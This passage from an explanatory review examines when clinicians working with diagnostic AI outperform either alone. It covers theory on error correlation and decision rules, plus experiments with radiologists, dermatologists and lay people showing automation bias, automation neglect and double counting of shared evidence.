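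Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. These figures are only a guide, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match.

Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. A doctor will usually know which symptoms matter, but can steer the model in other ways.

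In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's list of suspected diagnoses added. They told the models to do their own analysis even when given the list. When the list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than without the list, no doubt partly by copying. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

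Newer models that reason at length before answering were often harder to mislead. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with more of it. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models tested. Still, a doctor who types a hunch that the model then repeats doesn't have an independent second opinion. Asking about the case before mentioning the hunch would at least avoid that problem.

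The models in the Oxford study suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. Some may have missed a correct suggestion, and others may have seen it and rejected it. It is also unclear whether physicians in the NOHARM study overlooked or rejected the advice they left out. The remedy depends on the reason, because a clearer display would help doctors who overlook a recommendation, but those who reject it need a better reason to accept it.

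Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by simulating users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, 60.7% of final answers named a relevant condition. The simulated results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the decision to adopt a model's answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether any source supported it, and could change their own answer. They had to look at the model's answer before deciding, so they are unlikely to have overlooked it.

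Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model alone was right on 87.5% of the same decisions, so the physicians again improved without reaching the better partner. If they had always known whose answer to choose, they would have scored 94%. What they did choose depended heavily on the sources:

| | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought no source did |
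|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the sources seemed to support the model's answer, physicians made better decisions if the answer was right and worse ones if it was wrong. Showing sources is a common way to make medical AI more trustworthy, but here it may have made some wrong answers more convincing. However, the second row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the model. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously, in which case the sources didn't cause the difference. Experiments on medical images have studied the same decision with more control over what the clinician sees.

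For doctors using current models, the later steps seem to be the larger problem. In the NOHARM study, much of the missing advice had already appeared on the physician's screen, so better questions alone would not have recovered it. Short conversations may also have kept other useful advice from appearing, but the study didn't measure how much.

### What written cases leave out

In these trials, the "AI alone" works from a clinician's summary, written after someone has interviewed and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues make this point and warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician. The Oxford figures suggest how much a good summary helps, since the same models did far worse when untrained people had to supply the facts. If a model had to collect its own information in a clinic, the better-partner baseline might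 be much lower than 92%.

The doctors also can't do some things they could do in practice, such as examine the patient again, ask a relative what happened or wait two days to see whether the fever goes down. They have no history with the patient, and nobody suffers if they are careless. A doctor responsible for a real patient might question the model for longer than 1.8 exchanges, or, with a full waiting room, might not open it at all. It's hard to say in which direction these differences would change the results.

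The mix of cases is unusual too. Researchers chose cases difficult enough to separate good answers from bad ones, and ALLIANCE used three rare or easily missed diseases. Most people who visit a general practice have something common. For these patients, a model that suggests more possibilities could lead to needless tests, and a trial full of hard cases would hardly detect that harm. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward primary care visits.

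None of these trials followed patients to see whether they recovered, and all were too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters. In the NOHARM study, physicians working with GPT-5.4 wrote 202 plans. If working with the model caused a fatal mistake in one case in 1,000, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in a sample of that size.

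## When can a team beat both of its members at all?

A team can beat both of its members when each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. The clinician then has to recognize which cases those are, and the better the AI is, the fewer mistakes the clinician can make if the team is to beat it. Two competent partners can also do worse together than either would alone.

### When overriding the AI pays

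Suppose an AI is right on a share *a* of cases, and a clinician sees its answers and makes the final decisions. The clinician wrongly overrides a share *w* of the AI's correct answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the correct answers that survive and the second counts the errors that the clinician repairs. The team beats the AI only if repairs outnumber spoiled answers, so (1 − a)r has to exceed aw. Rearranged, the condition is

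r / w > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right 60% of the time, the team beats it only when the share of its errors that the clinician corrects is more than 1.5 times the share of its correct answers that the clinician spoils. A clinician who corrects 30% of the errors can then spoil almost 20% of the correct answers, and the team will still be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 92% of the time, the ratio must exceed 11.5, and the same clinician can spoil no more than 2.6% of the correct answers.

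A more accurate AI is harder for a clinician to improve on because it makes fewer errors to repair and gives more correct answers that the clinician could wrongly override. In 1,000 cases, the 92% AI makes 80 errors. A clinician who repairs half of them gains 40 cases, but loses that gain by wrongly overriding 40 of the other 920. The errors a better AI still makes may also be the ones that people find hardest, which would lower *r* as well.

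The condition also applies to any subset of the caseload. An AI that is right on 92% of all cases may be right on only 60% of those it is uncertain about. The main attraction of deferral is that the condition is easier for a clinician to meet when reviewing only those cases.

A team can also do worse than both partners. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 patients and the clinician alone on 75, with *w* at 0.15 and *r* at 0.30. The clinician changes 12 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 6 wrong ones, so the team is right on 74. This clinician is twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one, but when the AI is 80% accurate, that ratio has to be above 4 for the team to beat the AI.

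In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the model was right on 644 of 736 decisions. To beat it, physicians had to correctly override its wrong answers at more than 7 times the rate at which they overrode its correct ones. If keeping one's own answer against the model's counts as an override, they rejected at least 61 of its 644 correct answers and kept a right answer against 31 of its 92 wrong ones. The ratio of those rates is about 3.5, which explains why the physicians did worse than the model.

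Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always leaves the right one, but when there are more options, a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which its confidence was low. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

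The clinician also has to override the AI on the right cases, not just at the right rate. If the AI is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases and the clinician overrides 20% of its answers at random, accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. A warning that people rely on the AI too much addresses only the first loss.

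People sometimes override an AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which the treated group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and scored 2.7 points lower. Participants knew that the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time, so each extra override meant about 0.6 fewer correct answers on average.

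### Mistakes that both partners make

Overriding can't help on a case that both partners get wrong. The counts from the dermatology experiment imply this table, which compares the physicians' first answers with the model's:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

The physicians and the model were both wrong on 44 decisions, so even perfect choices between their answers would have reached only 94% accuracy. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that no procedure that picks one partner's answer case by case can exceed this ceiling. The ceiling is a much more demanding standard than the better-partner baseline. The physicians could have added at most 48 decisions to the model's correct answers, the ones that only they got right, or 6.5% of the total.

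The ceiling depends on how accurate the partners are and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

ceiling = 1 − share both get wrong

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a clinician 75%, the ceiling on their team's accuracy is 95% when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors lowers the ceiling to 88%. At 0.87, the highest correlation possible with these accuracies, the clinician is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. The ceiling is then 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy alone, so the clinician's supervision can lower accuracy but not raise it.

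In the dermatology experiment, the correlation between errors was only about 0.15. Independent errors would have raised the ceiling from 94% to 96%, but the physicians' final accuracy was 82.6%. Shared mistakes therefore explain little of the loss, which came mostly from cases where the right answer was available and the physicians chose a wrong one.

The ceiling applies when a team chooses between two finished answers, but partners who pool their evidence can sometimes exceed it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, so neither partner alone would diagnose it. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability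 is 83.1%, so combining the flags would catch a case that the team would miss by choosing between two verdicts of "probably healthy".

### Is there a cut-off for error correlation?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that, under certain assumptions, a team can beat both of its members if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a critical value, which is roughly the partners' accuracy when the two are equally accurate. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which each partner gives an answer and a confidence level. It assumes that confidence comes from a normally distributed signal with the same spread whether the correct answer is yes or no, and it excludes discussion that produces new answers.

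The published formula doesn't support this. For two partners with equal accuracy *a*, it reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy that gives 0.5, as claimed. At 80% it gives 3.2, whereas the accompanying text gives 0.8, and a correlation can't exceed 1. A footnote limits the formula to partners who do little better than chance, but the paper's examples use accuracies of 75% and 80%. Using the threshold to decide whether a clinical team can work would be unwise.

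An older model suggests that there is no such cut-off. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, also assumed normally distributed signals, and worked out how accurate an ideal combination of two partners would be. Rearranging their formula gives the gain over the stronger partner, measured in squared signal strength:

gain = (weaker − ρ × stronger)² / (1 − ρ²)

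Here "weaker" and "stronger" are the strengths of the partners' signals, and ρ is the correlation between the signals rather than between the final errors. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ equals the weaker strength divided by the stronger. In that case, the weaker partner is in effect a noisier copy of the stronger one.

An ideal combination of two equally accurate partners beats both of them unless their signals are identical, but the gain shrinks as the signals become more correlated. Suppose each partner is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. The combination would be right on about 88% if their signals were uncorrelated, 84% at a correlation of 0.4 and 81% at 0.8. At high correlations, the gain does little to justify the extra work.

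Steyvers and colleagues also estimated these correlations for people and image classifiers on a set of 4,800 pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. A person and an AI may therefore have more to offer each other than two people do. (When these researchers write of complementarity, they mean that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is different from synergy.)

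Other tasks give very different figures. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of recent language models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to take a contrarian view cut the correlation on the forecasting questions to 0.50, but only one of the 12 combinations of task and prompting strategy produced a negative correlation.

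Byun and Wilder also prove a more useful theorem. It takes the human alone as the baseline, so it concerns augmentation, and it assumes that nobody knows exactly how good the AI is. In the version for numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, using the AI is guaranteed to help if and only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is error)

Here δ is the smallest covariance one thinks plausible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the largest one thinks plausible between the two partners' errors. If γ is zero or negative, any positive δ is enough. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the human worse to compensate.

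A human who knows exactly how both forecasts relate to each other and to the truth can benefit from any new information in the AI's forecast, even if the two forecasts' errors are positively correlated. Much of the harm attributed to correlated errors therefore comes from not knowing how far to trust the AI.

### Why no fixed rule is always safe

Using partners whose probabilities are calibrated does not always avoid that problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as following whichever partner is more confident. They prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, it is less accurate than the worse of the two on some population of cases.

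A small example shows how this can happen. The table follows the recipe in their proof and describes 18 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Clinician's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | More confident partner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% | Disease (wrong) |
| 6 | Disease | 75% | 100% | Disease |
| 1 | Disease | 100% | 33% | Disease |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% | Disease (wrong) |
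| 6 | Disease | 100% | 75% | Disease |
| 1 | Disease | 33% | 100% | Disease |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. For instance, the clinician gives eight patients a 75% probability of having the disease, and six of them have it. Each partner alone is right on 15 of the 18 patients. Following the more confident partner gives only 14 correct diagnoses, and so does averaging the two probabilities.

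A calibrated 75% is an average over everyone who receives that number. The patients in that group to whom the AI gives 33% can differ greatly from the rest, and in this example they are all healthy. The general proof uses the same idea. A rule that doesn't always follow the same partner must contradict each of them at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a population in which the rule is wrong at those pairs, and add enough other patients to keep both partners calibrated.

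The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a partner who is completely certain. If a calibrated partner gives a probability of exactly 100%, nothing the other one knows can change the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one partner the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors. But following a partner who is 95% confident isn't guaranteed to be safe, and few diagnoses are completely certain.

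The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some setting, but it doesn't establish that any rule fails often or in a particular hospital. The result is also about accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If probability forecasts are scored by squared error instead, averaging the two partners' forecasts never does worse than the less accurate partner.

Most importantly, the rule doesn't account for how the partners' information is related. Someone who had studied past patients like these 18 would have noticed that a 75% from one partner and a 33% from the other always means a healthy patient, and with that knowledge the team would be right on all 18. Hospitals can collect records of such patients, and some methods for deciding which cases an AI should hand over learn from these records.

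### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Decision theory gives the opposite result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons perfectly by the rules of probability never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

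The proof depends on a simple inequality. Let *k* stand for the possible outputs of the AI, *j* for the clinician's possible actions, and f(j, k) for the expected benefit of action *j* when the output is *k*, weighted by the probability of that output. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the clinician sees the output and chooses the best action for it, while on the right, the clinician must choose one action for all outputs. The left side can't be smaller, because a clinician who sees the output can still take the same action every time. It is larger if some output would change the best action.

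An ideal clinician would therefore do at least as well with the AI as without it. They would also do at least as well as the AI alone, because they could copy all of its answers. This holds even if the AI is sometimes wrong, because an ideal clinician treats the AI's answer as evidence and allows for its errors.

This doesn't contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, because an ideal reasoner knows how the partners' information is related, which a fixed rule doesn't account for. But Good's theorem guarantees only that clinicians expect to gain, given their own beliefs. Hosiasson showed that over a series of bets, a person with more evidence actually gains at least as much as one with less, but that argument assumes probabilities that match actual frequencies. Neither result guarantees that a clinician with mistaken beliefs about the AI will do at least as well with the extra evidence.

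Good's principle also assumes that getting the information uses up nothing of value. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to the principle involve a hidden loss of this kind. A clinician, for example, could lose time reading the AI's output, or attention that would otherwise have gone to the patient. If a team falls short of the better-partner baseline on average, and the shortfall isn't due to chance, the cause must be such a loss or a mistake in combining the information.

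Amin and colleagues make the second possibility precise. For squared error and similar measures, they show that

gain over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

Both terms are zero or positive, and the penalty can be the larger of the two. The main example is a person who treats the AI's output as independent evidence when it rests partly on what that person has already seen. This mistake, called correlation neglect or signal dependence neglect, leads the person to count the shared evidence twice.

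Suppose the clinician and the AI are equally good, each with an average squared error of 0.500 alone. If the clinician already has 85% of the evidence behind the AI's output, the modeled error is 0.481 for an ideal combination and 0.522 for a clinician who counts the shared evidence twice. The double-counting team does worse than either member alone, even though the AI provided something new. In this example, that happens whenever the overlap is above 75%.

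With less overlap, the team can beat both partners even if the clinician double counts. But if the clinician keeps double counting as the AI improves, the AI alone eventually does better than the team at any level of overlap above zero. This would never happen with an ideal clinician, so in this model double counting is the only reason to remove the clinician.

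## Why do clinicians gain so little from seeing the AI's answer?

Clinicians usually notice an AI's answer, but they combine it badly with what they already know. In the most detailed experiment on this, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. They also treated the predictions as new evidence, although they could already see much of that evidence on the X-ray. Seeing the predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI outperformed most of them. Other experiments have found people following wrong advice, and the same person can give the AI too little weight on one patient and too much on another.

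### An experiment with 227 radiologists

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should look dark) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

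Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Each radiologist worked under all four combinations. In two of the three versions of the experiment, 68 radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimate changed when the prediction was shown.

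The AI was CheXpert, a model that estimates the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a reader ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. 78% of the radiologists scored lower. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

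When clinicians saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's narrowed by 18%. But their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. The average team therefore achieved neither augmentation nor synergy, though it was not worse than both partners. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%. For example, an opacity can be fluid, pus or blood, and a history of persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

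Radiologists' accuracy stayed about the same on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the uncertain middle of the range. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that a finding was absent. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

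Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The AI's effect was much the same for participants who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. Participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read these X-rays. They didn't dismiss the AI either, since only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought it was inaccurate.

### How radiologists weighed the AI against their own reading

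Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with an equation for log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0 and 30% becomes −0.85. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The equation is

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × AI evidence + d × log-odds before seeing the AI

The last term is the radiologist's own opinion, and d is the weight they keep on it. The AI evidence is how strongly the AI's score points towards the finding or away from it, and b is the weight the radiologist gives it:

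AI evidence = log(share of patients with the finding who get this score / share of patients without it who get this score)

It is positive if the score is more common among patients who have the finding than among those who don't. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1.

How much evidence the AI's score provides depends on which patients one compares. An ideal reasoner compares only patients about whom the radiologist has formed the same opinion, so the evidence includes only what the score adds to that opinion. A radiologist who compares all patients counts twice anything that both they and the AI have noticed, an error called signal dependence neglect.

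Clinicians can also make two mistakes when weighting the AI's output relative to their own evidence. Automation bias means giving the AI's output too much weight (b greater than d), and automation neglect means giving it too little (b less than d).

The version of the equation with double counting matched the radiologists' answers much better than the versions without it. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which means the radiologists kept nearly full weight on their own opinion and gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved as an independent source. They showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

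Agarwal and colleagues estimated what the AI's scores added by training a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from those scores and the radiologist's unaided answers. They compared the model's predictions with the unaided answers. This method works only if the unaided answers capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both noticed. They also did not register this part of the analysis in advance, so the exact weights are less certain than the result that the AI brought no average gain.

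An invented case shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 30% chance that this patient has the finding. The AI then gives 33%. Compared with the usual 10%, that score is evidence for the finding, worth +1.5 in log-odds. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow and raised their estimate from 10% to 30% because of it. Suppose also that the AI usually scores higher than 33% when a radiologist says 30% and the finding is present. The AI's score is then weak evidence against the finding, and its true added value is −0.2 in log-odds.

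Radiologist: 0.26 × 1.5 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.36, which is a probability of 41%

Ideal reasoner: −0.2 + (−0.85) = −1.05, which is a probability of 26%

The radiologist becomes more worried when they should become less worried, and this can change the patient's care. From the participants' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of a finding is above one in three. This radiologist would not have recommended follow-up without the AI, but does after seeing its score. An ideal reasoner would not recommend it with or without the score.

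### Why double counting does harm and caution alone does not

If the radiologist in this example gave the AI too little weight but made no other mistake, they would multiply the true added value of −0.2 by 0.26 and move from 30% to 29%. That step is smaller than the ideal reasoner's but in the right direction.

The same reasoning applies to every case. A person who only underweights the AI ends up somewhere between their original opinion and the ideal one. If that step carries them across the line for ordering follow-up, the ideal opinion must lie on the far side of the line too. Every decision they change is therefore one that an ideal reasoner would also have changed. They miss some of the benefit, but the AI cannot make their decisions worse on average. (The proof assumes that d is exactly 1. The estimate of 0.88 is close, but in the example it accounts for about two points of the rise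 from 30% to 41%.)

Automation bias alone can cause harm, because a person who gives the AI too much weight can move past the ideal opinion and change a decision they should have kept. Double counting can be worse, because it can shift their opinion in the wrong direction.

To check this, Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' unaided readings by how useful the AI's score seemed on its own and how much it actually added. The error in this table is the difference between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. This error averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

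| What the AI's score really added | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error with AI | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it appeared to, in the same direction | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Less than it appeared to, in the same direction | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Evidence in the opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists gained when the AI had more to add than it seemed to and lost when it had less. The three changes almost cancel when weighted by their shares. The estimated equation correctly predicts the direction of change in each row but underestimates its size, especially in the first row. The equation is therefore a useful simplification, but probably not a complete account of how radiologists think.

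Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because automation neglect limits the damage from double counting even though it wastes good information. If the radiologist in the example gave full weight to both opinions but still counted the shadow twice, their estimate would jump from 30% to 66%, even though they and the AI had each put the chance at about one in three.

### Who should decide which X-rays

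If radiologists make poor use of the predictions, a hospital may do better to show them fewer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to handle each case, given the AI's score. The AI could decide alone, a radiologist could decide without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist could decide after seeing it. The quantity to minimize was

total cost = m × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

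The decision loss measures errors in units of missed findings, and m is the dollar cost of one missed finding. Nobody knows the right value of m, so the researchers tried a wide range. The radiologist's time costs $10 per patient.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to 51%, and decide most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Whatever the cost, few cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, because the AI alone outperforms the assisted radiologist when it is confident, and its prediction tends to mislead the radiologist when it is not.

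The policy with the fewest errors also saves about $4.90 in radiologist time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read everything. It produces fewer errors than either the AI or the radiologist alone, which would be synergy, though the partners achieve it by dividing the cases rather than discussing them. With ideal reasoners, the best policy would be very different and would rely heavily on assisted reading. The case against assisted reading therefore depends on how radiologists currently use predictions, and training might change that.

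This is a calculation from experimental data, not a trial of the policy. It considers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases passed to them the same way they read an ordinary mix of cases.

The AI is also old, since the CheXpert model dates from 2019 and Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023. A more accurate AI would probably decide more cases alone, and one that could also read the clinical history might remove part of the radiologists' advantage. A hospital buying software now therefore shouldn't rely on the 51% figure. Double counting is a more general problem, because a newer AI will still detect much of what the radiologist sees in the same X-ray.

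The panel standard counts it as an error when a participant correctly spots something that most of the panel missed. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the panel clearly leaned one way and found a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the AI seemed harmful on uncertain cases only because the panel was divided on them, but it can't reveal mistakes that the whole panel shared.

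### When people follow wrong advice

To test whether people trust an AI too much, researchers usually show them some wrong AI answers on purpose and measure their accuracy on those cases. Earlier trials of this kind often found that physicians were less accurate when they saw a wrong prediction than when they worked without the AI.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested lay people and doctors. Nature Medicine published a version of the study in August 2026. The 623 lay participants each saw 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few sentences written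 by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Because the AI was usually right, people who saw the explanation gained the most overall. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would help more than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and telling someone that a melanoma is harmless is much worse than telling them that a harmless lesion is a melanoma.

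Even an ideal reasoner will sometimes follow a good AI into an error, so the fall in accuracy in the "AI wrong" column doesn't prove automation bias. Lay people were right 70% of the time alone and 76% with the AI, while the AI was right 83% of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying every answer. On the whole they used the AI too little, even though wrong advice clearly hurt them. To show automation bias in the strict sense, an experiment has to compare the weight people give the AI's advice with the weight that advice deserves.

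*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) comes closer to measuring misplaced trust, although it studied treatment, not diagnosis. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to treat or not, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

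In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47 for the others.

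Following the label made it harder to discover that the label was wrong. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how patients do without the drug. The physicians also had no other guidance and no reason to suspect that the AI was untested. The experiments had no comparison group with labels from another source, so physicians might have trusted a colleague's label just as much. In the second experiment, most of the error appeared even for patients the AI marked as unlikely to benefit, so seeing many patients recover after treatment seems to have misled the physicians more than the AI's labels did.

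### Do explanations help doctors?

The doctors in the dermatology study had a harder task than the lay participants. Xu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it, a gain of 21.5 points. The AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' medical knowledge.

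Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes lead author Orson Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the doctors' low starting accuracy suggests a simpler reason. They were right on 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. A wrong suggestion may often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, leaving the score unchanged.

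Medical students doing the same task were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right, which is some evidence that expertise matters. But Xu and colleagues classed anyone with that pattern as deferring to the AI, and a person who doesn't know the answer will show it too. The AI's top prediction was right on about 79% of the doctors' cases, so the doctors did far worse than the AI alone. About 60% of their answers included the right diagnosis among the three they listed. Many doctors apparently listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

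The doctors improved most when they saw the prediction alone and least when they saw the written explanation, the reverse of the pattern among lay people. Zewe reports this as a finding, but the 8-point difference has a confidence interval from 21 points worse to 4 points better with the explanation, so it could easily be chance. Doctors' confidence did appear to match their accuracy more closely with the written explanations than without AI.

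Other studies are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI more and felt surer of their diagnoses when it gave explanations. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported better accuracy as well. The accuracy result matters more, because greater trust in an AI is useful only when its answers are right.

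An explanation could in principle reduce double counting by showing the clinician which parts of the image influenced the AI. If the AI highlights a shadow that a radiologist has already considered, the radiologist could give the prediction less weight. None of these experiments measured whether anyone reasons this way. An explanation that describes the same shadow in fluent prose might instead make it feel like new evidence.

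### When radiologists keep their own answer

It is easier to tell when clinicians reject good advice in prostate MRI, because biopsies can establish who was right. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked eight practising radiologists to diagnose 75 cases each. For every case, the radiologist gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Accuracy was 63.2% for the radiologists alone, 66.2% for the team and 69.3% for the AI alone. This is augmentation without synergy, although the gap between the team and the AI could be due to chance in this part of the study.

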